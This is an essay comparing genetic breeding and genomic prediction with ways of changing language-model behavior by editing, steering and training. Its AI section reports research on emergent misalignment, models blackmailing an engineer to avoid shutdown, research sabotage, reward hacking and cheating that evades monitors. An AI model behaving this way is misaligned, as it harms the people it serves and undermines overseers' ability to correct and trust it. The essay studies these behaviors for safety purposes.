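*From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reports mixed success in forecasting the results. At generation 65, geneticists' estimate of the gain from one more round of selection was close to the average gain so far. But progress over the whole century was much greater than anyone could have predicted from the original plants. Many helpful variants were probably rare at the start, and some may have begun to matter only after selection had changed the rest of the genome. New mutations may also have contributed. Growing conditions changed too, and the high-protein strain's gain rose from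 0.14 to 0.26 points a generation after the researchers began adding nitrogen fertilizer in generation 53.

The experiment passes a version of the dose test, but only for the average of a strain, not for a single plant. Breeders can stop selecting when the average reaches the value they want, or reverse the direction of selection. After 48 generations, they began selecting for low protein within the high-protein strain, and protein fell. However, protein in the high-protein strain has not risen for about 40 years, and seeds from both low strains germinated poorly.

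Breeding does worse on side effects. Between generations 67 and 99, protein in the high-protein strain rose from 22.8% to 26.9% of the kernel, while starch fell from 32.7% to 23.4%. The strain lost more than twice as much starch as it gained in protein, so protein didn't simply replace starch. Over 80% of the genome regions that Dudley links to protein in a cross between the high and low strains also affect starch. Oil hardly changed in the high-protein strain. Its kernels are also tiny, and most of the increase in protein came from alpha-zeins, which lack several essential amino acids. The breeders succeeded in raising the protein content they measured, but the result would disappoint a farmer who wanted more nutritious feed.

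### Milk, fertility and genomic selection

Dairy farmers ran into the same problem on a much larger scale. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average Holstein cow's yearly milk yield rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. By 2004, cows took about 30 days longer to conceive, and selection for milk had also raised veterinary costs.

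Selection, rather than better feed or harder farming conditions, was the main cause of the extra milk and the lost fertility. The University of Minnesota had kept a herd without selection since 1964, under the same conditions as a selected herd, and the unselected cows' milk yield and fertility did not change. Selection also shifted the frequencies of about 40% of the genetic markers that Ma and colleagues checked. Some of the regions that changed contain genes involved in fertility, and variants there that raised milk yield tended to lower the pregnancy rate.

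Such trade-offs can also block change. The gene *DGAT1* has the largest known effect on milk production, yet the frequencies of its versions have hardly changed since the mid-1980s. The version that increases fat reduces milk and protein, and breeders wanted all three.

For most of those 40 years, nobody was selecting for fertility. The US evaluation of breeding animals didn't include the pregnancy rate of a bull's daughters until 2003. Even then, progress was slow, because fertility has low heritability and breeders had to wait years for a bull's daughters to grow up and have calves.

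*Genomic selection*, which US breeders began adopting in 2008, removed most of the wait. Researchers estimate marker effects from animals with known records and use them to calculate what amounts to a polygenic score for a newborn calf. The US system uses 78,964 markers (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022, *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*). Breeders can now use a bull widely before he has any milking daughters.

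García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, measured the results of seven years of genomic selection. The average age of the fathers of new breeding bulls had fallen from about seven years to less than two and a half. Yearly genetic gains had risen by 50 to 100% for milk, fat and protein, and were three to four times as large as before for traits with low heritability. Fertility, lifespan and udder health, which had declined over the decades, were improving quickly. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, found that yearly gains rose by 33 to 71% in three breeds in France.

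Breeders could improve milk and fertility together because they ranked animals on a weighted total of many traits. The US system now evaluates over 50 traits. Suppose bull A's daughters should give 500 extra kilograms of milk but score 2 points lower on fertility, while bull B's should give 400 extra kilograms and score 1 point higher. On milk alone, A ranks higher. If each point of fertility is worth 50 kilograms of milk, A's total is 400 and B's is 450, so B ranks higher. Mitchell and Cheney had this in mind when they argued that the side effects of different variants can cancel out.

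Dairy breeding comes closer to predictive control of polygenic traits than any attempt in humans. Its forecasts hold up for groups of animals. *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* cites a check on young cows in which the real gains sometimes exceeded the predicted ones. Breeders can also choose roughly how fast each trait changes, but not how much milk a particular cow will give. For decades they failed to control side effects on fertility, then largely succeeded once they measured it. They may still be missing other side effects. In North American Holsteins, average inbreeding rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016 (*Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection*), and inbred animals are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful variant.

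Breeders did not need to know what most of the markers do, but they did need a constant supply of new measurements. The markers mostly sit near the causal variants, and each generation reshuffles the DNA a little, so the estimated effects slowly go out of date. The effects also differ between breeds. Cole says continued progress depends on farm records, although many people asked when genomic selection began whether farms could stop keeping so many. The US database now holds DNA results from more than 10 million animals.

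Breeders can also tolerate failures, since they arrange millions of matings and don't have to breed from the animals that turn out badly. Doctors who edit an embryo don't have that option. Training a neural network is more like breeding in this respect, because a developer can discard a bad version and try again.

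## Changing model behavior by editing, steering and training

A developer can change a model's behavior by editing, steering or training it. Editing rewrites particular weights, such as those that seem to hold a certain fact. Steering changes the activations and leaves the weights alone. Training adjusts many or all of the weights until the model's replies improve by some measure, much as dairy breeders raised milk yields without knowing which genes they were changing.

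Editing depends most on understanding the model's internals, and training doesn't require that understanding. If it were the main source of control, edits should be the most reliable way to change behavior and training the least.

### Rewriting one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the best-known editing method. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a developer first has to find where the model stores the tower's location. Meng's team located facts by causal tracing. They gave the model a sentence about a subject and added noise to the tokens of the subject's name, so that the model could no longer give the right answer. Then they restored the original activations one at a time. In the Eiffel Tower example, if restoring an activation brings "Paris" back, that activation probably carries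 the fact. The activations that mattered most came from neurons in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.

The next step treats a table of weights in one of these layers as a kind of dictionary. The table turns one list of numbers, the key, into another list, the value. Here the key identifies the Eiffel Tower and the value holds information about it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which tries the method on a different type of language model, describes how the edit works. A program uses gradient descent to find a new value that makes the model answer "Rome", then changes the table so that the tower's key produces this value. In a simplified version, the effect on any key is

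new output = old output + overlap × (tower's new value − tower's old value)

The overlap is 1 for the tower's own key and 0 for a key at right angles to it. If the key for the Arc de Triomphe overlaps the tower's key by 0.1, the edit moves the Arc's output a tenth as far as the tower's. ROME limits this spillover by using statistics on the keys of many other subjects.

A rank-one edit changes each weight in a table by the product of two numbers, one for the weight's row and one for its column. A table with 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns has about 10 million weights. The edit may alter all of them, but 8,000 numbers describe it completely, and a program can make all the changes in one operation. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify which layer someone has edited, and finds clues in the altered weights to what kind of fact they changed.

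Meng's team tested ROME by inserting false facts into GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). They checked whether each model gave the new answer to reworded questions and still answered correctly about similar subjects. Ordinary finetuning (further training on examples) made GPT-J state the new fact every time, but the model then got nearly 90% of the questions about similar subjects wrong. Every other method they tried, apart from ROME, either failed to apply the new fact to reworded questions or gave the same new answer for unrelated subjects. ROME did reasonably well on both checks, so it partly passes the side-effect test, at least for the neighboring facts the researchers checked.

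### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Edits made with ROME carried over to new wordings of a fact best in the layers that causal tracing had picked out. Meng's team took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested, one fact at a time, whether editing works better in the layer where tracing locates the fact. The traced layer was almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit, and edits often succeeded in layers where the fact didn't seem to be stored.

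Because layers add to a running total, an edit can put "Rome" in at many different points, as long as later layers still read it. Casgevy likewise relieves sickle cell disease without changing the faulty gene. So an intervention's success doesn't show that the original cause was in the place that people changed.

Hase and colleagues tested one way of locating facts, and a better method might be a better guide to where to edit. Some researchers skip this step. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether editing methods can change a model's moral judgments, applies ROME to a software library's default layer instead of using tracing to choose one. It treats the last token of the phrase describing an action as the thing to look up, though it is not obvious that a model looks up a moral judgment as it might look up a tower's location. Its main experiments use GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and the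 evidence on editing comes largely from models that are very small by current standards.

### The facts that an edit misses

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that depend on it. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should no longer name it as a landmark in Paris. The editing methods tested, including ROME, often failed to change these related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

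The dictionary picture suggests one reason. The edit changes what the model retrieves for the tower's key, but the model may use Rome's key to answer a question about the sights of Rome. Its answers can then place the tower in Rome but omit it from a list of Rome's landmarks.

Edits can also disturb facts that should have stayed the same. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tested ROME and three later editing methods on a two-layer network trained on made-up facts. Editing a fact about one entity could distort how the network represented others. The researchers think this distortion explains why editing can damage a model's wider knowledge and reasoning.

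Small disturbances add up when a developer makes many edits. Suppose each of 1,000 edits overlaps an unrelated key by 0.01, and the edits push that key's output in random directions. The sum of random pushes grows with the square root of their number, so the total disturbance would be about √1,000 × 0.01, or 0.32 of the change made to a deliberately edited fact.

Facts are also an easy case for the dose test because a statement such as "the tower is in Rome" is either true or false. A tendency to flatter people comes in degrees, and because it has no single subject, it has no obvious key to edit.

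### Making a steering vector

Researchers usually make a steering vector by contrast. They run the model on some texts that express a concept and some that don't, and record the activations at one layer. Then they calculate

vector = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

and, while the model writes its reply, they add a multiple of the vector at each token:

steered activation = original activation + α × vector

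The number α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose average activations are (4, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it. The difference is (3, 0), and rescaling it to length 1 gives (1, 0). With α = 2, steering adds (2, 0), so an activation of (2, 5) becomes (4, 5).

Any other difference between the two sets of texts also ends up in the vector. In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the replies that contained a concept, while the model to be steered wrote the replies without it. The vectors may therefore partly reflect the difference in style between the two models. Geneticists face the same problem when a study of height mixes Dutch and Italian participants.

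The method suits refusal well, since refusal depends largely on one direction in many chat models.

### Steering compared with asking

AxBench is a test of how well different methods can make a model bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its replies to ordinary instructions. Wu, Arora and colleagues used 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma-2 models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Another language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

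score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply that gets 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and a reply that gets 0 points on any of the three ratings scores 0. Golden Gate Claude would do badly on this test whenever it talked about the bridge instead of answering the question.

The researchers also tested most of the methods on detecting whether a passage contains a concept. The detection score is the chance that a method gives a higher reading to a passage with the concept than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

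| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which finetunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations | 0.098 | 0.940 |

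Prompting the model worked best for changing its behavior, followed by finetuning. Steering with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features worked less well than steering with a simple difference between average activations, which needs only 144 example texts per concept.

A direction or layer that is useful for detecting what a model represents may be a poor place to change it. The linear probe was almost the best method for detecting a concept but nearly the worst for adding it. When the researchers used labeled examples to choose better SAE features, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Hase and colleagues found something similar with facts.

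The AxBench researchers couldn't calculate the right steering strength from the vector, so for each concept they tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and kept the one that worked best. With every method, stronger steering made the replies follow instructions less well. In the earlier of the layers they tested, increasing the strength beyond a certain point also made the concept less evident.

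In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. When they used supervision to choose and label the features, SAEs steered nearly as well as LoRA. Wu, Arora and colleagues, who created AxBench, had already blamed poor labels for part of the SAEs' weak result. The improvement is large, but LoRA was still well behind prompting in the original test. The improvement also depends on labeled examples, and SAEs were attractive partly because they could find useful features without them.

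The results probably don't carry over to every use of steering. Both models were small, and adding a topic is easy to request in a prompt. Safety researchers more often want to suppress something a model does despite its instructions, and a user with a jailbreak may get around a prompt. SAEs have done better on at least one task of this kind. Wu, Arora and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAE steering stopped a model from using regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code, and balanced control against side effects as well as any method tested. Still, there's little sign that steering catches up with prompting as models grow. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma model and nearly 1.1 on the larger one, while the difference between averages scored much the same on both.

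### One vector and many prompts

An average score can hide large differences between prompts. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan and colleagues found that a vector's effect varied widely from one input to another, and that some inputs produced the opposite of the intended effect. Some vectors also stopped working well after reasonable changes to the prompt.

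A steering vector can be applied at the wrong strength even if its effect is perfectly consistent. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse 5% of a set of harmless requests instead of 20%. If the model has a 20% chance of refusing each request, and the vector multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor every time, that factor has to be about 0.21 to lower the odds from 0.25 to about 0.053.

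Now suppose the developer applies the same vector to a different set of requests. The model has a 5% chance of refusing 80 of them and an 80% chance of refusing the other 20, so the average is again 20%. Steering lowers the 5% to about 1.1% and the 80% to about 46%. The new average is

0.8 × 1.1% + 0.2 × 46% ≈ 10%

which is twice the target. The developer could find a better strength for this set by measuring refusals at several values of α. But people will send another mix of requests next month, and the right strength will change with it. To know the dose in advance, a developer would need to know how the model responds to each kind of request, which the vector alone doesn't reveal.

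### Training without a map

After a language model's initial training, developers usually train it further in two ways. In finetuning, they collect examples of good replies and change the weights to make such replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each prompt, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Developers can do both without knowing what any weight does.

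The weight changes produced by training can be surprisingly simple. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that when reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning, the largest rank-one part of the weight change is enough to recover over 99% of the improvement. This part has the same form as a ROME edit. Gradient descent can therefore find a simple and very effective change that nobody would have known how to write by hand. But a simple change can still have wide effects, and recovering the gains on reasoning tests doesn't show what else it altered.

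### Narrow lessons with broad effects

A striking side effect of training is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They finetuned GPT-4o and other models on coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The models learned to write insecure code. In conversations unrelated to programming, they also sometimes gave harmful advice or said that AIs should enslave humans. This broader change did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for the same kind of code for a computer security class.

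An edit or a steering vector would probably not have suggested this outcome, because the examples never mention enslaving anyone. The comparison with the security class suggests that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code, as well as the code itself. Other researchers have since found directions in activation space, called persona vectors, that may help predict such shifts.

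Training can also spread good behavior. Anthropic had found that models from several companies, including its own, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop this. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three scenarios, involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

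The researchers first finetuned the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and behaved well. The rate of misconduct fell only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant thinking through its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on temptations like those in the test did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misconduct. The researchers warn that this kind of training can also make the test unreliable for detecting a broader problem.

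The researchers did better with data that looked much less like the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant, which isn't tempted to do anything itself, gives a thoughtful answer. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations, 1/28 as many as in the larger set of temptations, produced the same improvement on the test. The model trained on them also had the best overall results on the audits. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Before training, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the rate of bad behavior was 19%.

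Released models show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on artificial temptations, almost never committed blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the broader methods.

Both lines of work suggest that the apparent reason for an action affects how broadly training on it changes a model's behavior. Training on insecure code had broad effects when the assistant seemed to be deceiving its user, and training on good conduct generalized further when the assistant explained it. But the evidence comes from experiments on particular models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They expected most of the successful changes to help, but they could not have calculated that one dataset would give 15%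 and another 3%. They tried many versions and measured the results, as maize breeders did with each year's ears.

How widely such training works is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning aimed at traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction improved its models on a broad range of safety tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results with two newer open models. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, or that the models had less room to improve.

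### Traits that nobody rewarded

Darwin noticed that breeders who select for one trait tend to change others by accident. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology describes the same effect in reinforcement learning. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. For a language model, a trait could be how often its replies flatter the user. When the trait depends only on the text of the prompt and reply, the equation is

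change in the average trait = covariance of (trait, growth factor)

The growth factor is the number by which a training step multiplies a reply's probability. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. If replies with the trait tend to have high growth factors, the trait becomes more common, whether or not anyone rewarded it.

For example, suppose that 60 of every 100 replies are correct, and that a training step makes correct replies 1.1 times as likely. Their share rises to 66%, so wrong replies become 34/40, or 0.85, times as likely. Suppose also that half of the correct replies and a quarter of the wrong ones agree with a hint from the user. Before the step, 30 + 10 = 40% of replies agree with the hint. Afterwards the share is

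30 × 1.1 + 10 × 0.85 = 41.5%

so agreement has risen by 1.5 points although the reward depends only on being correct. Over hundreds of steps, such changes can become large.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, with about half a billion weights, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers. The suggestions were right 10 to 90% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. They then tested each model with suggestions that were always wrong. After just 100 training steps, the models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. They had learned to follow suggestions because doing so was an easy way to earn rewards.

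The Price equation tracked the rise closely, but the researchers needed the model from both before and after each training step to calculate the growth factors. The equation therefore explains, after a change, which replies produced it. Forecasting a change would require estimating the growth factors before training, perhaps from the rewards.

Training can also make internal traits harder to measure. A model may represent flattery along one direction before training and a slightly different one afterwards, so a rise or fall in the reading along the old direction could reflect a shift in the direction rather than a change in the trait. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem by training only the layers after the one they measured. The genetic markers that dairy breeders use go out of date in a similar way.

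The researchers suggest that hitchhiking could explain emergent misalignment. This is plausible but they didn't test it, and Betley and colleagues found the effect in models finetuned on examples rather than trained with rewards.

### Which traits spread in varied training

Developers who want to prevent unwanted traits need to know which kinds of training favor them. In December 2026, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced a framework for this, called Trait Selection Decomposition, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They describe it as a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. They checked it on several reinforcement learning setups.

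One of its predictions is that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work on many tasks. Such a strategy could be useful, like checking one's work, or it could be *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what the scoring program rewards and produces that, whether or not the developer intended it.

Training on varied tasks could favor strategies that work in all of them over tricks that work in only one. Suppose training consists of 10,000 steps spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, and each step that rewards a strategy multiplies its odds by 1.001. A trick that works in only one kind of task is rewarded in 100 steps, so its odds grow by a factor of about 1.1. A strategy that works in every task is rewarded in all 10,000 steps, so its odds grow by a factor of about 22,000. It could start out 10,000 times less likely than the trick and still overtake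 it. The odds of real strategies don't grow at a constant rate, but a strategy that works in every task still has an advantage.

*Physics of RL*, an essay that explores a similar toy model, finds that when reward-seeking is rarer at the start of training, more variety can still make it dominant by the end. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking becomes dominant and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires about the same proportional increase in variety.

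Evidence from real models is mixed on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later versions of a model from one reinforcement learning run more often followed their grader's preferences when these conflicted with those of users or other authorities. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The models were trained differently, so both results could be correct. A useful theory should eventually predict which kinds of training produce reward-seeking.

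When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unused tools and more varied standing instructions to their safety training, the model's behavior improved faster in the blackmail scenario and the other two. With more variety, behavior that the training consistently rewards may spread to more situations, which is good if the rewards match the developer's intentions.

### Precision, reach and side effects

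These methods can't be ranked by how much they depend on a map of the model's internals. Suppose regulators withdraw a drug and a developer wants a model to stop recommending it. An edit could change the model's answer to "Is this drug approved?" while affecting few other facts. But the model might still recommend the drug to someone who described their symptoms without naming it, because their prompt wouldn't use the drug's key.

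A steering vector would affect every conversation, including those about cooking. The developer could limit unwanted effects by applying the vector only when a detector identifies a conversation about medicine, which is reasonable because simple detectors did well in AxBench. Even then, the right steering strength could differ between a patient's question and a pharmacist's.

Training on a few thousand varied conversations would probably work best for questions that describe symptoms, use brand names or are written in other languages. But it might also make the model reluctant to recommend similar drugs that are still safe, or more cautious about medicine in general. The developer would have to test for these effects, because looking at the training data couldn't rule them out. The easiest option might be to mention the drug's withdrawal in the model's standing instructions.

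Developers are also trying to combine the broad effect of training with the precision of editing by deciding in advance where a model will store something, so they don't have to find it later. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. If developers instead penalize the cheating that an automated monitor detects, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

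With GRAFT, the model still learns from the replies that the monitor flags, but those replies update only a designated set of weights, which developers remove after training. This can prevent even kinds of cheating that the monitor can't detect, probably because the designated weights supply a general tendency to cheat, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn one. So far the researchers have tried GRAFT only with small models and simple monitors.

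Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to knowledge that people could use for good or harm. It isolates this knowledge in separate modules during a model's original training, so developers can later switch each module on or off. Biologists can't do the same for traits that already depend on thousands of scattered variants, because they can't rerun evolution and control where those variants end up. AI developers can retrain a model, but they have to choose what to isolate before they start, so a behavior that nobody anticipated won't have its own module.

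## Tests of forecasts made from sequence, wiring and activations

To pass the forecasting test, a forecast has to beat one made without looking inside the system. Even a simple forecast can be hard to beat. If it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who always predicts a dry day is right 90% of the time. Researchers call this kind of forecast a *baseline*, and several forecasts made from genomes and cells have done worse than one. Detailed access has helped most when the forecasters already knew the relevant mechanism or had a record of what happened when people changed the system.

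### Polygenic scores and parents' heights

The obvious baseline for a genetic forecast of height is the height of the parents. Scores from the first association studies explained far less of the variation in height than parents' heights, but newer scores do about as well. Yengo and colleagues found that a genetic score built from a study of 5.4 million people explained about 40% of the variation, while the average height of the two parents explained about 44%. The two together explained about 54%.

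The score is more useful within families. Two brothers have the same parents, so the baseline gives them the same forecast and can't predict which will be taller. Suppose a score explains 40% of the variation in height in a population, siblings' heights have a correlation of 0.5, and the score's effects are the same within families as between them. The brother with the higher score should then be taller in about 72% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

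For some traits, the effects within families are much smaller. Parents who carry variants associated with more schooling may also bring up their children differently, so a score can partly measure the home environment. In 2018 Augustine Kong and colleagues tested this in Iceland, using the versions of variants that parents had not passed on. A score made from these versions, which can't act through the child's own body, had about 30% as large an effect on the child's education as a score made from the versions the child inherited. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues estimated that direct effects made up about half of the association between their score and educational attainment. Halving an effect cuts the variation it explains to a quarter, so a score that explains 12% of the variation among strangers would explain only about 3% through direct effects, which is the relevant figure for parents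 choosing among their own embryos.

The height score is also much less accurate outside the European-ancestry groups that supplied most of its data. In 2023 Yi Ding and colleagues showed that accuracy tends to fall gradually as a person's DNA differs more from that of the people in the original study, even among people whom researchers usually put in one group. Predictions from parents' heights don't have this problem, although they are less accurate when children grow up with much better or worse food than their parents had.

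### Models that predict gene activity from DNA

A polygenic score predicts a trait from DNA without modeling the biology in between. *Sequence-to-function models* are neural networks built to model the first part of that biology. They take a stretch of DNA and predict laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene is in liver cells. AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, can take a million DNA letters at once. Researchers usually train such a model on most of the genome and test it on regions they held back. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) reviewed these models in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* and found that they do well on held-out regions but give inconsistent results for genetic differences and unfamiliar cell types.

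A model can do well on held-out regions without predicting how gene activity differs between people. Suppose activity ranges from 0 to 100 across genes, but the activity of any one gene differs by only about 2 between people. A model that correctly predicts each gene's average but ignores individual variants will score very well across genes, yet give everyone the same forecast. In 2023, two research groups tested Enformer, an earlier model of this kind, on people whose DNA and gene activity had both been recorded. It often got the direction of the difference between people wrong. An ordinary linear model fitted to people's own variants and gene activity predicted these differences better. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaGenome in 2025, it described personal genomes as a known challenge for such models and said it had not designed or tested AlphaGenome for them.

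Nagai and colleagues think the way researchers train the models is part of the problem. Many genes do similar work in every cell, so a model trained on many cell types at once can lower its overall error by learning mostly what those cell types have in common. It may then miss the features that distinguish closely related cell types. Wendy Bickmore told Quanta Magazine that she expects AlphaGenome to be useful, but that the data on all the body's cell types, and on how they change during development, are missing.

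Looking inside these models doesn't yet solve the problem. Researchers can use gradients to estimate how much each DNA letter contributes to a forecast, but Nagai and colleagues warn that these estimates can be unstable even when the model forecasts held-out regions accurately. Sparse autoencoders trained on genomic models also split and merge features, as they do in language models.

*Genomic language models* learn from DNA alone, without measurements of gene activity. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) checked whether five of them had learned a simple rule about bacterial promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene. In *E. coli*, a stretch rich in the letters A and T can compensate for a mutation that weakens a promoter, but only if the stretch is in the right place. The researchers gave each model pairs of artificial sequences with the same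 letters, one with the stretch in the right place and one with it in the wrong place, and compared how natural the model rated them.

The five models favored the correct sequence in 40 to 52% of pairs, which is no better than chance. They mostly gave higher ratings to sequences with more As and Ts, regardless of position. A formula with about 100 parameters chose correctly 98% of the time, but Cheng and Zhang had built the correct positions into it. A version that knew only the order and spacing of the parts scored 92%, and one with no information about position scored 56%. The formula's success shows that the task is solvable, and that a rule biologists worked out by experiment helped more here than training on a great deal of DNA sequence. It doesn't show that small models learn better than large ones, because the formula was given the positions.

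### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

Biologists would also like to predict how a cell will respond when they silence a gene or make it more active. Several groups have trained large models on data from millions of cells, hoping the models will learn enough about cells in general to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

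They began with an experiment in which other researchers had made 100 genes more active one at a time, and 124 pairs of genes more active together, in a line of human leukemia cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then asked for forecasts of the other 62 pairs. One baseline assumed that nothing would change. The other simply added the two separate effects, on a logarithmic scale:

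forecast for A and B together = effect of A alone + effect of B alone

If gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and gene B triples it, the baseline forecasts a sixfold increase from the two together. It used none of the training data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors.

Addition can't predict interactions, so the models might still have been useful for finding them. The experiment contained 5,035 cases in which a pair's effect on a gene clearly differed from the sum. None of the models found these cases better than the baseline that predicts no change, which can detect an interaction without using any information about the genes. Suppose A and B each double a gene's activity but together only triple it. Addition predicts a fourfold increase, so the true result is lower than expected. A forecast of no change is also lower, so it counts as detecting the interaction.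 A model that had learned how genes work together should have done better than this baseline.

The researchers then tested forecasts for single-gene changes that were absent from the models' training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a forecast that always gave the average result of the training experiments. A linear model trained on similar experiments in another cell line performed best. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped only a little, whereas training on experimentally altered cells helped consistently. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had asked the models' developers to check their code, which makes it less likely that the poor results came from misusing the models.

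A model's score can depend heavily on whether it is measured on gene activity or on changes in that activity. Changing one gene typically alters tens to hundreds of others and leaves thousands alone, so a prediction of no change is already nearly right. In *The Delta Gap*, Gao (2026) tested GEARS, a model that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also included, on 509 genes it had not seen silenced. The correlation between predicted and observed gene activity was 0.977, where 1 is perfect agreement, but for the changes alone it was 0.076. Predicting the average change every time gave 0.267. Gao then retrained GEARS to match the changes, which raised its score to 0.179. The retrained model got the direction of change right for 68% of genes, compared with 57% for the average, so it had learned something that the average misses. On another dataset, the original model scored 0.548 for the changes.

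Scores can also overstate how well the average predicts the effect of silencing a particular gene. Silencing any important gene may make cells sick in similar ways, and the average captures that shared response without distinguishing one gene from another. Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, found that simple averages performed about as well as established models on ten datasets. They proposed comparing each forecast with the typical disturbed cell, so that a model gets no credit for predicting what all disturbed cells have in common.

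Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, go further and attribute most of the bad results to the measures used. A good measure should give a near-repeat of the experiment a clearly better score than a forecast that contains no information about the gene in question. If the near-repeat scores 0.90 and the uninformative forecast 0.88, even a skilled model can barely outscore the uninformative forecast. Across 14 datasets and 13 measures, they found that several common measures failed to separate the two clearly. On the better measures, deep-learning models beat the average and the linear model, and sometimes beat addition for pairs of genes.

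In *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, a talk given after this criticism, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) point out that the alternative measures have faults too. For example, a measure of only the genes that changed most doesn't penalize a model for predicting changes in genes that stayed the same. They suggest also predicting outcomes people care about, such as how fast cells multiply. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that the dispute is still open and that the right measure depends on the intended use. That seems fair. Miller and colleagues give good reason to doubt that the models have learned nothing, but a large advantage over simple methods should not depend so heavily on the choice of measure.

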